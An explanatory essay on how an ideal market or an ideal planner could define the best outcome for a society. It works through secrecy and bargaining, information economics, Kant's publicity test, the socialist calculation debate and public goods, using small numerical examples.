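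Obadia (2026) takes up the idea in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which envisages agents that faithfully represent people and bargain for them with low transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, also expects agents to cut these costs dramatically, but argues that the results will depend on whether the agents work within a single company's platform or across many. A shopping site's own agent, for example, may not search very hard for a better price elsewhere.

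## What changes when nobody can keep secrets?

By definition, people in an ideal market make every deal that would benefit everyone involved. If they can hide what a deal is worth to them, they will miss some of these deals, even when talking takes no time, effort or money. The definition therefore needs the secrecy-free condition, which says that nobody can hide anything from anyone else. This condition allows the missed deals, but it also prevents some useful arrangements that work only if people don't know something.

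### A bicycle that doesn't sell

Petra has a bicycle that Yusuf might buy. It could be worth anything from £0 to £100 to each of them, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. If they both know both values, they trade whenever Yusuf's is higher. This happens half the time, and the gap between the values is then about £33.33 on average, so the expected gain from trade is about £16.67.

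Suppose each knows only their own value. Both write down a price, and if Yusuf's is higher, he buys the bicycle for the average of the two. Honest prices would secure every worthwhile trade, but Petra does better by writing more than the bicycle is worth to her, because she loses a few sales but earns more on the rest. Yusuf has the same reason to write less. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium of this game in which Petra writes two-thirds of her value plus £25, and Yusuf writes two-thirds of his plus £8.33. If the bicycle is worth £40 to her and £60 to him, she asks for £51.67 and he offers £48.33, so she keeps it and they lose a gain of £20. They trade only when the bicycle is worth at least £25 more to him than to her.

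No other way of bargaining would do better on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed this using the revelation principle. Whatever the rules, a coordinator could ask both people for their values in confidence, work out how each would have bargained, and carry out the result. Neither would gain by lying, since the coordinator already bargains as well as possible on their behalf. So it is enough to study rules that give people no reason to lie. The rules must also let each person expect to lose nothing by taking part, and no outsider may add money. If the possible values spread continuously over overlapping ranges, no such rules secure every worthwhile trade.

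Rules that secured every worthwhile trade would have to give Petra and Yusuf an average of £16.67 each to keep them honest. But the trades produce an average of only £16.67 for the two to share, so an outsider would have to supply the other £16.67.

Without a subsidy, the best rules give up the trades with small gains. If we count £100 as 1, a gap of size *g* in Yusuf's favour has probability density 1 − *g*, so the expected gain is

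∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from *g* = 1/4 to *g* = 1, which is 9/64.

That is £14.06. Petra and Yusuf miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the total gain.

| Arrangement | They trade when | Chance of a trade | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open values | Yusuf's value is higher | 1/2 | 1/6 (£16.67) |
| Private values, best rules | Yusuf's value is at least £25 higher | 9/32 | 9/64 (£14.06) |
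| Private values, price fixed at £50 | Petra's value is below £50 and Yusuf's is above | 1/4 | 1/8 (£12.50) |
| Private values, broker who maximises profit | Yusuf's value is at least £50 higher | 1/8 | 1/12 (£8.33), including the broker's profit |

Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, point out that the fixed price does nearly as well as the best rules and is much simpler because neither person has to guess what the other will do. The last row comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite, who show that a broker controlling the only way to trade will restrict trade further.

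Secrecy does not always prevent good deals. If the bicycle is worth either £10 or £40 to Petra and either £0 or £30 to Yusuf, a fixed price of £20 secures every worthwhile trade. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that even with secrecy, the best rules always secure at least half of the gains available with open values, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The losses from secrecy vanish as the number of traders grows, so it matters most in small groups, such as neighbours in a dispute over noise. In such disputes, it also favours whoever already holds the right. McKelvey and Page (2000) found in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* that, in the cases they studied, even the most efficient rules favour the status quo, contrary to the claim that costless bargaining leads to the same result regardless of who starts with the right.

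Banning lies would not solve the problem. Yusuf isn't lying when he offers £48.33 for a bicycle worth £60 to him, and he can decline to reveal his limit. The market's other ideal conditions allow this, so the definition also needs a condition against secrecy. Once Petra and Yusuf know what the bicycle is worth to each other, they can see that there is £20 to share, though they still have to agree on how to share it.

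### Who would pay to find anything out?

Suppose shares in a mine sell for £100 and will turn out to be worth either £80 or £120, with equal chances. A survey costing £1,000 would show which. A trader who pays for the survey and gets good news will start buying. If other people see this and work out why, the price rises to £120 before she can profit, and she has wasted £1,000. So nobody pays for the survey and the price stays at £100, although a trader who could buy without being noticed would gain by paying for the survey.

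In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz formalised this puzzle in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices reveal everything that informed traders know, and information costs money, the market may have no equilibrium. In their model, an equilibrium exists when prices also move for unrelated reasons, such as random changes in the supply of shares. Other traders then can't tell whether a high price reflects good news, so the informed ones earn enough to cover their costs. More of this noise makes prices less informative, but it also leads more people to buy information, and in the model the two effects cancel exactly.

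In a market without secrets, everyone learns the survey's result as soon as anyone does. No noise conceals what a trader knows, so nobody would commission the survey in the hope of trading on its result. This need not be bad, and Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether fully informative markets would be best for society.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that a secret can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to the group as a whole. In its example, each person will receive 200 units of corn next year if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. If only one person learns that the weather will be good, she can sell her claims to bad-weather corn, which she knows are worthless, and end up with 333 units. Her profit comes entirely from the people who bought those claims. If everybody learns the forecast, prices change at once and everybody gets the same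 200 units they would have had anyway.

People may even join together to produce such information. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Each owner is sure his horse will win and expects to make $90 from betting. No owner would pay for the race alone, but several would share the cost. If they could see each other's reasons, they might be less confident and decide not to fund the race.

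Information is useful to everyone when it changes what people produce. If the farmers can use one unit of corn to grow 25 more in good weather or 24 more in bad weather, but not both, a forecast lets them choose the right one. Private profit is a poor measure of this benefit, since someone with a secret forecast may do better by trading on it than by changing what she grows. In an ideal market, the farmers can instead fund forecasts by agreeing to share the cost on condition that everyone contributes, just as the rich donors in Scott Alexander's Economists' Paradise agree to end hunger. Without secrets, people lose one motive for research, but an ideal market can replace it where the research is worth its cost.

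Partial openness is harder to judge. *Information Percolation with Equilibrium Search Dynamics* (2008) models people who search for each other and exchange what they know. It shows that giving everybody some extra public facts makes them share less private information, and in one example welfare falls.

### News that comes too early

Greta and Hugo farm on opposite banks of a river. Each year the river floods one bank, with either equally likely, and the farmer on that side earns nothing while the other earns £100. For both farmers, the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so the first pounds matter most. Without insurance, each has an expected utility of ½√100 + ½√0 = 5, the same as from a guaranteed £25. But if they agree in advance to split their earnings equally, each is guaranteed £50, which has a utility of about 7.1.

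Suppose that before they sign, someone announces which bank will flood. If it is Greta's, Hugo will earn £100 and has no reason to share it, and Greta has nothing to offer him. The announcement has made insurance impossible. Before it comes, each farmer's prospects are worth only £25, instead of the £50 they would be worth with insurance, so each would pay up to £25 to delay the announcement until after they sign.

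Hirshleifer showed that a community of people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. *Relational Communication* (2019) describes the general pattern, which the economists Bergemann and Morris explained in 2016, as more information can add conditions to what people are willing to do and so leave fewer possible outcomes. Before the announcement, Greta and Hugo need only find the deal worthwhile on average, but afterwards each must find it worthwhile knowing who has been lucky.

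The loss depends on what people know and when. If neither farmer can predict the flood, they can be completely open with each other and still insure. If Hugo can predict it, openness means that Greta learns it too, and insurance is impossible. Similarly, if everyone could read their medical future at birth, people who knew they would stay healthy would have no selfish reason to share the costs of illness. An ideal market in which people know all the facts from the start therefore gives one farmer £100 and the other nothing, while a market that lets them sign a contract before they learn the facts gives each £50. Both outcomes are on the Pareto frontier, so the definition has to specify when bargaining begins. Alexander's agreements work for the same reason as the farmers' insurance, because people make them before they know who they will be.

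Idealised preferences have this problem too. A fully informed Hugo who cared only about his own income would vote against flood insurance in every year that Greta's bank was going to flood. Most people who buy house insurance never need it, and with full knowledge, many of them would want their premiums back.

### Facts, preferences, plans and commitments

"No secrets" covers several kinds of openness, and people could have one without the others. A town might publish every fact about a building site without asking residents to reveal the lowest payment they would accept for putting up with the building.

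| If everyone knows the… | People can | But it may also |
|---|---|---|
| facts | choose what to produce more wisely | end insurance and the profit from finding things out |
| preferences | make deals with small gains | show how much someone would pay to avoid harm |
| plans | prepare, object or coordinate in time | help others get in first or hold out for more |
| commitments | trust people who have bound themselves | make threats believable |

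In the dispute over the vacant plot, Carla needed to know about Ada's plan to use solvents and the fact that they would set off her own asthma. Petra and Yusuf needed to know each other's preferences. Revealing a plan can be a disadvantage for anyone who has to deal with many people. A railway company that needs land from twenty farmers might buy it cheaply if nobody knows the route. Once all the farmers know the route, each can demand nearly all the profit from the railway. In an ideal market the company and the farmers still reach a deal, but the farmers may receive far more of the gains.

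### How readable intentions help people cooperate

David Gauthier, who called the perfect market a "morally free zone", argued that self-interested people have reason to become trustworthy if others can partly see what they are like. He compared straightforward maximisers, who break an agreement whenever they would gain by it, with constrained maximisers, who keep agreements with anyone they expect to do the same. If people were opaque, straightforward maximisers would do better, because others couldn't tell whom to avoid. If people were transparent, nobody would make a deal with a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their intentions better than chance but not perfectly.

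Suppose two people each get £2 if both keep an agreement and £1 if they make none. If only one keeps it, she gets nothing and the other gets £3. Half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time; otherwise they make no deal. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, she wrongly trusts him 20% of the time.

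A constrained maximiser then earns £1.80 on average from her own type and £0.80 from the other, or £1.30 overall. A straightforward maximiser earns £1 from his own type and £1.40 from the other, or £1.20 overall, so it pays to be trustworthy. If constrained maximisers wrongly trusted him 30% of the time, they would earn £1.25 and he would earn £1.30. With no mistakes at all, they would earn £1.50 and he would earn £1.

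The argument therefore depends on how well people can read each other, and cooperation is most likely in a world without secrets. It also depends on people being unable to change once others have read them. If Yusuf sincerely intends to pay next week but can drop the intention tomorrow, Petra learns little by seeing it today, because she needs to know that he has bound himself to paying.

### Why threats survive

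Being able to make binding commitments that everyone can see is just as useful to an extortionist. Suppose a factory owner installs a siren that costs him £10 a day to run and would deprive his neighbour of sleep she values at £150 a day. He gains nothing from the noise, but threatens to sound it unless she pays him £100 a day. If she can't see his intentions, she may refuse because she doubts he would waste £10 a day. If she can see that he has irrevocably committed to carrying out the threat, she is better off paying. Since he can also see her preferences, he knows he could demand £149.

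Openness does protect her against some threats. She can see through a bluff, and nobody can blackmail her by threatening to reveal a secret. She can also visibly commit herself to never paying. If she does this before the owner commits himself, the siren is useless to him. But he may commit first, and if both commit before seeing what the other has done, the siren sounds every day and both lose.

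An ideal market needs both openness and a rule against extortion that distinguishes threats from ordinary bargaining. In the earlier example of the factory with a noisy machine, the owner may also ask the neighbour to pay for quiet. One way to distinguish running the machine from sounding the siren is to ask what he would do if she could never pay him. He would still run the machine, because it earns him £100 a day, but he wouldn't bother with the siren. Openness makes this test much easier to apply, because everyone can see the owner's reasons. We would still need to explain why the test should matter and decide whether he was entitled to run the machine at all.

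### Kant's publicity test

In democratic politics, people usually value openness for its effects. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, describes transparency as something promised to help accountability and integrity. Immanuel Kant gave a different moral reason in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. If I have to hide my principle because everyone would rightly resist it if they knew it, I am treating them unjustly. For example, a government that signs treaties intending to break them when convenient can't announce this principle, because no other state would sign.

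When nobody can keep secrets, plans that rely on concealment fail, so people have little reason to try them. The siren owner's threat still passes Kant's test, because it works best when everyone knows about it. Kant recognised that a principle is not right merely because someone can state it openly, since a person with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything.

The test also doesn't require people to reveal everything about themselves. It applies to principles, and a principle may permit secrets. A hospital can announce that it keeps medical records confidential, and a state can announce that ballots are secret. Both policies still work once announced. Someone who accepts Kant's reason for openness can therefore consistently reject a world without privacy.

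### The case for a society without secrets

Some writers would like to abolish secrecy in practice. *The Transparent Society* develops an idea from a 1998 book by David Brin, who imagined surveillance that everyone could use, so that ordinary people could also watch their watchers. It argues that crimes would be much harder to get away with and that politicians and police would face pressure to be honest. People might give more to charity if their friends could see what they gave, and researchers would have accurate statistics about every part of life. The author also hopes that people would become more tolerant once they saw how odd everyone else is.

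One commenter expected such a plan to stop halfway, exposing ordinary people's lives while exempting powerful people on grounds such as national security. The author replied that any attempt that stopped there should be undone completely. This is a serious objection to the policy, but it doesn't affect a definition that stipulates complete openness. Another objection affects both, which is that watching the police does not help much if they can still do what they like to the people watching. Equal access to recordings also doesn't give everyone an equal ability to use them, and a well-organised mob can persecute someone in full view. The author also worried that many laws may be tolerable only because nobody enforces them consistently.

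Openness can also interfere with voting. A person who can prove how she voted can sell her vote, or be punished for it. Brian Kogelmann extends the argument for secret ballots to legislators. In his proposal, as *Your Book Review* reports, citizens would know which bills passed and by how many votes, but not how each legislator voted, and much of the debate would be private. This matters for any definition that relies on an idealised vote, because if everyone can see the votes and make binding deals about them, rich people can buy the result and the vote becomes another market.

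Another forum writer sees openness as a way to strengthen popular control. If even the most powerful organisations could not keep secrets, the public would know what each of them valued. People who disliked an organisation's values could coordinate to shut it down or build a replacement. The writer calls this a more direct kind of democracy, as opposed to control by the market. But the same knowledge would help customers boycott the organisation and investors sell their shares. Openness also doesn't determine whether the public has the right to close an organisation against its owners' wishes.

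### When people want privacy for its own sake

The arguments so far have been about secrecy as a means to something else, such as a better price or a safer vote. Many people also simply want to keep certain things about themselves private. *The Secret in the Information Society* builds on the sociologist Georg Simmel to argue that secrecy is fundamental to individual freedom and that personal secrets need protection from digital surveillance.

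Suppose Mei would pay £500 a year to keep her diary private, and her neighbours would agree not to read it for £100. A deal between them would benefit everyone, but a market without secrecy rules it out. The market's outcome is therefore not on the Pareto frontier, unless we exclude every outcome with privacy from the set of possible outcomes. Excluding them would override Mei's preference before any trading begins.

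Mei's preference might also change. After years without privacy, she might stop caring who read her diary, or stop writing one. *The Transparent Society* grants that people seem to have "an instinct for shyness" even in very open communities, but doubts that they would be worse off without privacy. Perhaps most would adapt, but as with brainwashing, their later contentment would not show that the change was good for them. The definition is supposed to satisfy the preferences people bring to the market, so it can't rely on preferences they acquire by living in it.

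A defender of the definition can reply that the openness is only hypothetical. We imagine people who know everything about each other, ask what they would agree to, and give the result to the actual people, who still have their secrets. The imagined people could even agree to protect the actual people's privacy. This answers much of the objection, but someone bargaining with people who knew her every wish might still ask for less, or for something more respectable, because she was embarrassed, and the outcome would then reflect more than her preferences.

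The bargainers may not need to know each other's secrets. Petra and Yusuf missed their deal because the coordinator knew only what they chose to report. A mediator who already knew both values could have Yusuf buy the bicycle for £50 without telling Petra that he would have paid £60. The mediator could also arrange the farmers' insurance without revealing who would be flooded. Mei might still object to the mediator knowing what is in her diary, but her neighbours would not have to know. The market would then depend on one party who knew everything and whom everyone could trust, and an impartial planner would need the same knowledge.

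## What would an ideal dictatorship choose, and when would it match the market?

In an ideal market, a mediator who knew everyone's secrets could arrange every worthwhile deal, but people would keep what they own unless they agreed to give it up. An ideal dictator has the same knowledge and can also decide who gets what. The outcome depends on whether the dictator follows their own wishes or chooses impartially for everyone.

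Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people in an economy with 12 sacks of rice and 12 sacks of beans. Ann owns all the rice and 6 sacks of beans, and Ben owns the other 6 sacks of beans. Each gets a utility of ln *x* + ln *y* from *x* sacks of rice and *y* sacks of beans. Doubling someone's rice always adds the same amount to their utility, so an extra sack adds more for a person who has few.

### A ruler with wishes of their own

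If Ann rules and cares only about her own meals, she takes all 24 sacks. Ben would do the same if he ruled and were selfish. A kinder Ann might count Ben's utility at a third of her own. She would then keep 9 sacks of each good and give him 3 of each. If she cared about him as much as about herself, they would each get 6 sacks of each good.

All of these rulers give a definite answer, because only one person decides. But the answer may ignore everyone except the ruler, and full information may not change that. If Ann knew exactly how hungry Ben was, she might share more, or she might not care.

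If all possible rulers would choose the same outcome once they were fully informed, the definition would not need a dictator. If they would choose different outcomes, the best outcome would depend on who ruled, and Ben has no reason to accept Ann's favourite as best for both of them. We could stipulate that the ruler has good will, but we would then have to define good will without mentioning the best outcome, which was Chappell's difficulty with perfect rulers.

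So only an impartial planner's choice could plausibly define the best outcome for a society. That choice still depends on the welfare weights. With equal weights, the planner gives Ann and Ben 6 sacks each of every good. If Ann's utility counts three times as much as Ben's, she gets 9 sacks of each good and he gets 3.

The kinder Ann makes the same choice as this second planner, but her weights depend on how fond she is of Ben and would change if she and Ben quarrelled. A planner's weights should come from a principle that Ben could also apply. How to justify a particular set of weights is a separate question.

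### How a planner can use a market

Now suppose Ann and Ben trade at market prices. They have the same tastes, and there is as much rice as beans, so a sack of rice trades for a sack of beans. Ann's property is worth 18 sacks and Ben's is worth 6. Each spends half on rice and half on beans, which leaves Ann with 9 sacks of each and Ben with 3.

A planner who wanted Ann and Ben each to have 6 sacks of rice and 6 of beans could hand out the sacks. Or Ann could first give Ben her 6 sacks of beans. She would then own all the rice and he would own all the beans, and they would trade six sacks for six. According to the second welfare theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome, under certain conditions, if somebody redistributes property first.

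The proof in Border (2019), *The welfare theorems and the core of an economy*, compares the set of total quantities of goods that would be enough to make everyone better off than in the chosen outcome with the set of totals the economy could supply. Because the chosen outcome is efficient, these sets don't overlap. If both are convex, meaning that any mixture of two points in a set is also in that set, a straight line fits between them (or a flat surface, if there are more than two goods). The slope of the line gives the prices. At those prices, anything a person likes better than her share costs more than her share is worth, so she keeps what she has.

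Convexity can fail if goods are much cheaper to produce on a large scale. The redistribution also must not discourage people from working or trading. Real governments mostly tax what people earn or buy, which gives people a reason to earn or buy less. An ideal planner who knew everyone's abilities could set each person's transfer in advance, so that nothing anyone did would change it.

A planner who knew that much could distribute the final shares without a market. The theorem is more useful to a planner who knows roughly how rich each person should be but not which goods each person prefers.

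### The weights behind a market outcome

We can also start from the market's outcome and look for a planner who would have chosen it. Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that one exists, because a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. According to his abstract, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper, each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from slightly more to spend.

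DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, derives this in a few lines. Suppose a planner moves a spoonful of rice from Ann to Ben. At the market outcome, rice adds to Ann's utility at a rate of 1/9 per sack and to Ben's at 1/3. A planner with equal weights would therefore make the transfer. If Ann's utility counts three times as much, her loss equals his gain, since 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, and the planner leaves the rice where it is. In general, the market's weights λ satisfy

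λ(Ann) × *m*(Ann) = λ(Ben) × *m*(Ben),

where *m* is a person's marginal utility of wealth. This works for every good at once, because each person buys a good until its marginal utility equals its price times *m*.

| Who decides | Weights, Ann : Ben | Ann gets, of each good | Ben gets, of each good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, caring only about herself | 1 : 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Market, present ownership | 3 : 1 | 9 | 3 |
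| Planner who gives Ann triple weight | 3 : 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Market, after Ann gives Ben 6 sacks | 1 : 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Planner with equal weights | 1 : 1 | 6 | 6 |

Every row is on the Pareto frontier. An ideal market and an impartial planner can therefore reach different points that are both efficient. A character in Equitable Growth's *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (2003) explains that to defend the market's point as the best one, we would have to believe that moving wealth from any person to any other would do no good.

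With logarithmic utility, the weights are proportional to wealth, so someone a thousand times richer counts a thousand times as much. This matters even when nobody can redistribute anything. Some models of climate policy use Negishi's weights to avoid recommending huge transfers to poor countries. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Elizabeth Stanton's paper about this practice, DeLong objects that good policy should weight everyone's utility equally whether or not redistribution is possible. Suppose a flood barrier can save either two spoonfuls of Ann's rice or one of Ben's. With equal weights, we should save Ben's, because 1/3 is more than 2/9, but with the market's weights, we should save Ann's.

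But the claim that markets favour the rich depends on how we measure utility. The function √(*xy*) ranks every bundle of rice and beans in the same order as before, so it describes the same preferences. With this function, an extra sack's worth of goods adds the same utility however rich a person is, and the market's weights are equal. A planner with equal weights would approve of the market's outcome, but no more than of any other efficient division. To say that the market gives Ann more weight, we have to assume that an extra sack benefits her less than it benefits Ben. Most people would find this obvious, but we can't infer it from preference rankings alone.

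The weights may not be unique either. Lena and Omar's economy had three equilibria, each with different weights. Their weights are equal when a loaf costs 1 apple. Omar's weight is about 4.9 times Lena's when a loaf costs 3.25 apples, and hers is about 4.9 times his when it costs 0.31.

The weights are even less definite if Ann and Ben bargain directly. Ann can manage on what she owns, so she would reject any efficient deal that gave her less than about 8.5 sacks of each good. Ben has no rice, so he would accept almost anything. They could therefore agree on any deal that matches weights of 2.4 to 1 or more in Ann's favour.

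### Could a ministry replace the market?

Economists argued for decades about whether a planned economy could work as well as a market economy. Bradley and Mosca (2014), in *Enrico Barone's 'Ministry of Production'*, credit Barone's 1908 article with showing that an efficient planned economy is possible in theory. In *The Ministry of Production* (Barone, 1908), the state owns resources such as land and factories, while people keep their labour and personal belongings. The ministry divides the income from state property by a formula that Barone leaves the community to choose on ethical grounds.

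This economy has no money, but the ministry still needs rates at which people can exchange their work for bread or coal. It adjusts the rates until no change would let the winners compensate the losers and still come out ahead. At that point, the rate for each good equals its cost of production, and that cost is as low as possible. Free competition satisfies the same two conditions. Barone concluded that prices, salaries, interest, rent and profit would reappear, "though maybe with other names".

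For example, suppose the ministry wants people to save so that it can build machines. It announces a reward for postponing consumption, which is in effect an interest rate. It then sees how much people save and checks whether the new machines would produce enough to pay the reward. If they wouldn't, it tries another rate.

Barone also gave a shorter argument, that if the state takes over some property and pays out the income from it, people are in the same position as if each had owned a share. Suppose the state takes Ann's rice and gives her and Ben half the proceeds each. Each then has 6 sacks' worth of income from the rice and owns 6 sacks of beans, so they each end up with 6 sacks of each good. If the state instead gives Ann all the proceeds, she ends up with 9 of each good and Ben with 3, as when she owned the rice.

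He did find that the ministry might do better than a market with one price for each good when the cost per unit falls as output grows. Suppose a book costs £90 to typeset and £1 per copy to print. Four readers would pay £20 for it and six would pay £5. At £20, the publisher takes £80 and spends £94. At £5, the publisher takes £50 and spends £100. No single price covers the cost, but a ministry could charge the two groups different prices and collect £110. An ideal market could also produce the book if the readers could bargain with the publisher instead of taking the price as given.

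Solving Barone's equations is much harder than writing them down. Barone thought that if production methods never changed, officials could collect everybody's demands and find the right rates on paper, though the work would be gigantic. But they can't work out the cheapest methods in advance, so they would have to try new ones on a large scale, and some of the ministry's ventures would fail, as firms do in a market.

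In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. He allowed that people could still trade consumer goods, such as cinema tickets. But the community would own every steelworks and machine, and because nobody would trade these, they would have no market prices. Planners who wanted to build a railway therefore could not tell which way of building it was cheapest.

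In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the prices by trial and error. In his scheme, as described in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993), a planning board announces a price for each means of production. Managers take these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and set output so that one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board then raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus. Lange thanked Mises for showing socialists how much they needed sound accounting. *A Challenge to Marxian economics* (Kyn, 1968) quotes his suggestion to put a statue of Mises in the hall of the Central Planning Board.

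A planner who wanted Lena and Omar's equal outcome could not rely on Lange's method, because that outcome is unstable. Lange assumed that there would normally be one set of prices to find and that the board would find it.

By 1967, Lange thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he wrote that the market looked like a "computing device of the preelectronic age". He admitted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer. He also thought present prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, because investment changes supply and demand. Building a television industry, for example, creates the demand for television sets.

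### Does perfect knowledge answer Hayek?

Hayek's main objection in 1945 was that much of the information needed for the equations exists only in scattered pieces. He mentions a shipper who earns his living by using steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full. A ministry can't get this kind of knowledge from statistics, which leave out the details that make it useful. In a market, people can act on what they know without anyone collecting it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

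Hayek wrote that to give all this knowledge to a single mind is "to assume the problem away". This is a powerful objection to an actual ministry but a much weaker one to a definition, because a definition only has to stipulate the knowledge. Hayek granted that one mind with all the information could conceivably reach the market's solution, but added that even this mind would have to give each resource a numerical value, much like a price.

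The ideal market also has extreme requirements. With 100 goods and only 20 events that may or may not happen, insuring against every risk takes more than 100 million markets. In *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness*, Shalizi wonders whether the two ideals trade off, so that we can reduce what a planner must know only by adding markets that are costly to take part in.

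We can stipulate that an ideal planner knows everything relevant only if there are facts for it to know. According to Cottrell and Cockshott, some later defenders of Mises and Hayek argue that nobody can even write down the equations, because people discover new methods and products by competing. Cottrell and Cockshott reply that a planned economy could set aside a budget for experiments. An ideal planner would instead need to know the results of experiments that nobody had run. There may well be a fact about how an unbuilt factory would have performed, but it is less clear that there is one about whether Ines, who was choosing between the island and the city, would have loved something nobody invented, since that might depend on how she came across it.

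Even a planner with perfect knowledge would have to decide whose needs come first. Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, describe a separate argument that Hayek made in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He argued that a single plan requires a complete ranking of everyone's needs, including, for instance, whether more hospital beds should come before more trains. Hayek held that no such ranking exists, because each person cares about only part of society and these partial rankings often conflict. People might all want a plan but disagree about its contents, and he feared that planners would then set democracy aside.

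### When a market resembles a single person

A planner with fixed weights makes every choice according to a single ranking of outcomes, but a market's results may not fit any single ranking, at least if we look only at the total quantities of goods.

Suppose Lena's utility is 0.1 ln(apples) + 0.9 ln(loaves) and Omar's weights are reversed. Together they have 20 apples and 20 loaves. If Lena owns three-quarters of everything, a loaf costs about 2.3 apples, because she wants bread and has most of the wealth. If Omar owns three-quarters, a loaf costs about 0.4 apples.

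A stranger then offers them a loaf for 1.5 apples. If Lena is richer, they accept, because they value a loaf at more than 1.5 apples. If Omar is richer, they refuse and would rather sell the stranger a loaf at that price. The totals and the offer are the same in both cases, so someone who cared only about the totals would give the same answer both times.

Ann and Ben are a special case because they have the same tastes and spend their wealth in the same proportions however rich they are. The prices of rice and beans therefore wouldn't depend on who owned them, and from outside, their market looks like one person. We could describe Lena and Omar's market as ranking outcomes by who gets what, but the matching planner's weights would change whenever ownership did.

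People in a market may also turn down gains that a planner would take. Suppose one deal would cost Ann £1 and give Ben £10, and another would cost Ben £1 and give Ann £10. If either can veto a deal and neither can compensate the other, Ann blocks the first and Ben blocks the second, although the two deals together would make each £9 better off. A planner who valued their pounds equally would accept both deals, and so would Ann and Ben if they could agree on the pair in advance.

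### Goods that everyone values a little

With billions of people, much depends on whether they can reach such agreements. Forethought examines moral public goods, such as relieving poverty in distant countries or ending factory farming, which many people want for moral reasons but few would pay for alone. Nobody can limit the benefit to those who paid, because everyone who wanted the good is pleased that it exists.

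In Forethought's model, 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each gets a utility of

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what she spends on basic goods for herself, *y* is what she spends on personal projects that nobody else values, and *g* is what everybody together spends on the shared good. A dollar for her own projects is worth five billion times as much to her as a dollar for the shared good. But if all 10 billion people agree to give a dollar each, her dollar brings $10 billion of the shared good, which is worth twice as much to her as a dollar for her own projects.

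| Who decides | Basic goods | Personal projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal owners, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal owners, full coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |
| Impartial planner, equal weights | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The last row follows from the same utilities. A planner who adds them up values a dollar for the shared good at 0.05 and a dollar for anybody's projects at 0.025, so the planner makes the same choice that fully coordinated people would. Each person then gets a utility of 505, compared with 260 when people spend their money separately.

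This match depends on the weights. If one person had more than twice the average weight, the planner would spend nearly all of the $99 trillion on that person's projects, but if their weight were slightly less than twice the average, their projects would get nothing.

By definition, an ideal market includes the agreement to fund the shared good, but Forethought doubts that people could reach it voluntarily, even with very advanced technology. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses. If it requires only 90% to sign, each person hopes that enough others will sign without her. Agreement would be easier if nobody could keep secrets, because whoever drafted the contract could see who would benefit from signing.

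But someone who saw the contract coming might deliberately change her values so that she no longer cared about the shared good. The contract would then leave her out, and other people would pay for what she used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. A definition can avoid this problem by adding a condition that counts only the preferences people had before they expected to bargain. For real societies, Forethought favours spreading power widely and letting governments tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for.

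Coordination may matter less if people have other preferences. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, regardless of how much good each dollar does. If they kept doing so, coordination would change nothing.

In some cases, even a selfish dictator would fund more of the shared good than anyone else would. Suppose ten people have 100 units of wealth between them, and each wants 1 unit for herself and then cares only about the shared good. A dictator would keep 1 unit and spend 99 on the shared good, while ten equal owners would keep 10 in total and spend 90. The dictator spends more only because the other nine people are left with nothing. An impartial planner would also spend 90 if each person's first unit does more good in her hands than it would if spent on the shared good.

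The shared good may also be terrible. Forethought gives the example of people who agree to punish wrongdoers excessively. If enough people wanted this, a fully coordinated market would provide it, and so would a planner who added up everyone's preferences, unless idealisation changed those preferences first.

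## Can different people's idealised preferences be combined?

If idealised people still disagreed, someone would have to choose a rule for combining their preferences, and two theorems from the 1950s limit the choice. Arrow proved that no rule that uses only people's rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions. John Harsanyi proved that a planner who meets certain other conditions must add up people's utilities, but his theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets.

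### Would idealised people agree?

In his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow described a philosophical tradition, which he traced to Rousseau and Kant, that holds that each person has two rankings. One governs her everyday choices, and the other is what she would want under ideal conditions. On this view, the second is her truer ranking and is the same for everyone, so a vote helps people discover the ranking they share and does not have to settle a conflict between them.

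Arrow looked for enough similarity between people's attitudes to make collective choice possible, but did not think a society needs complete unanimity (Cato and Lutz, 2018, *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies*). He suggested that widespread desires for freedom, equality and a longer life might provide that similarity.

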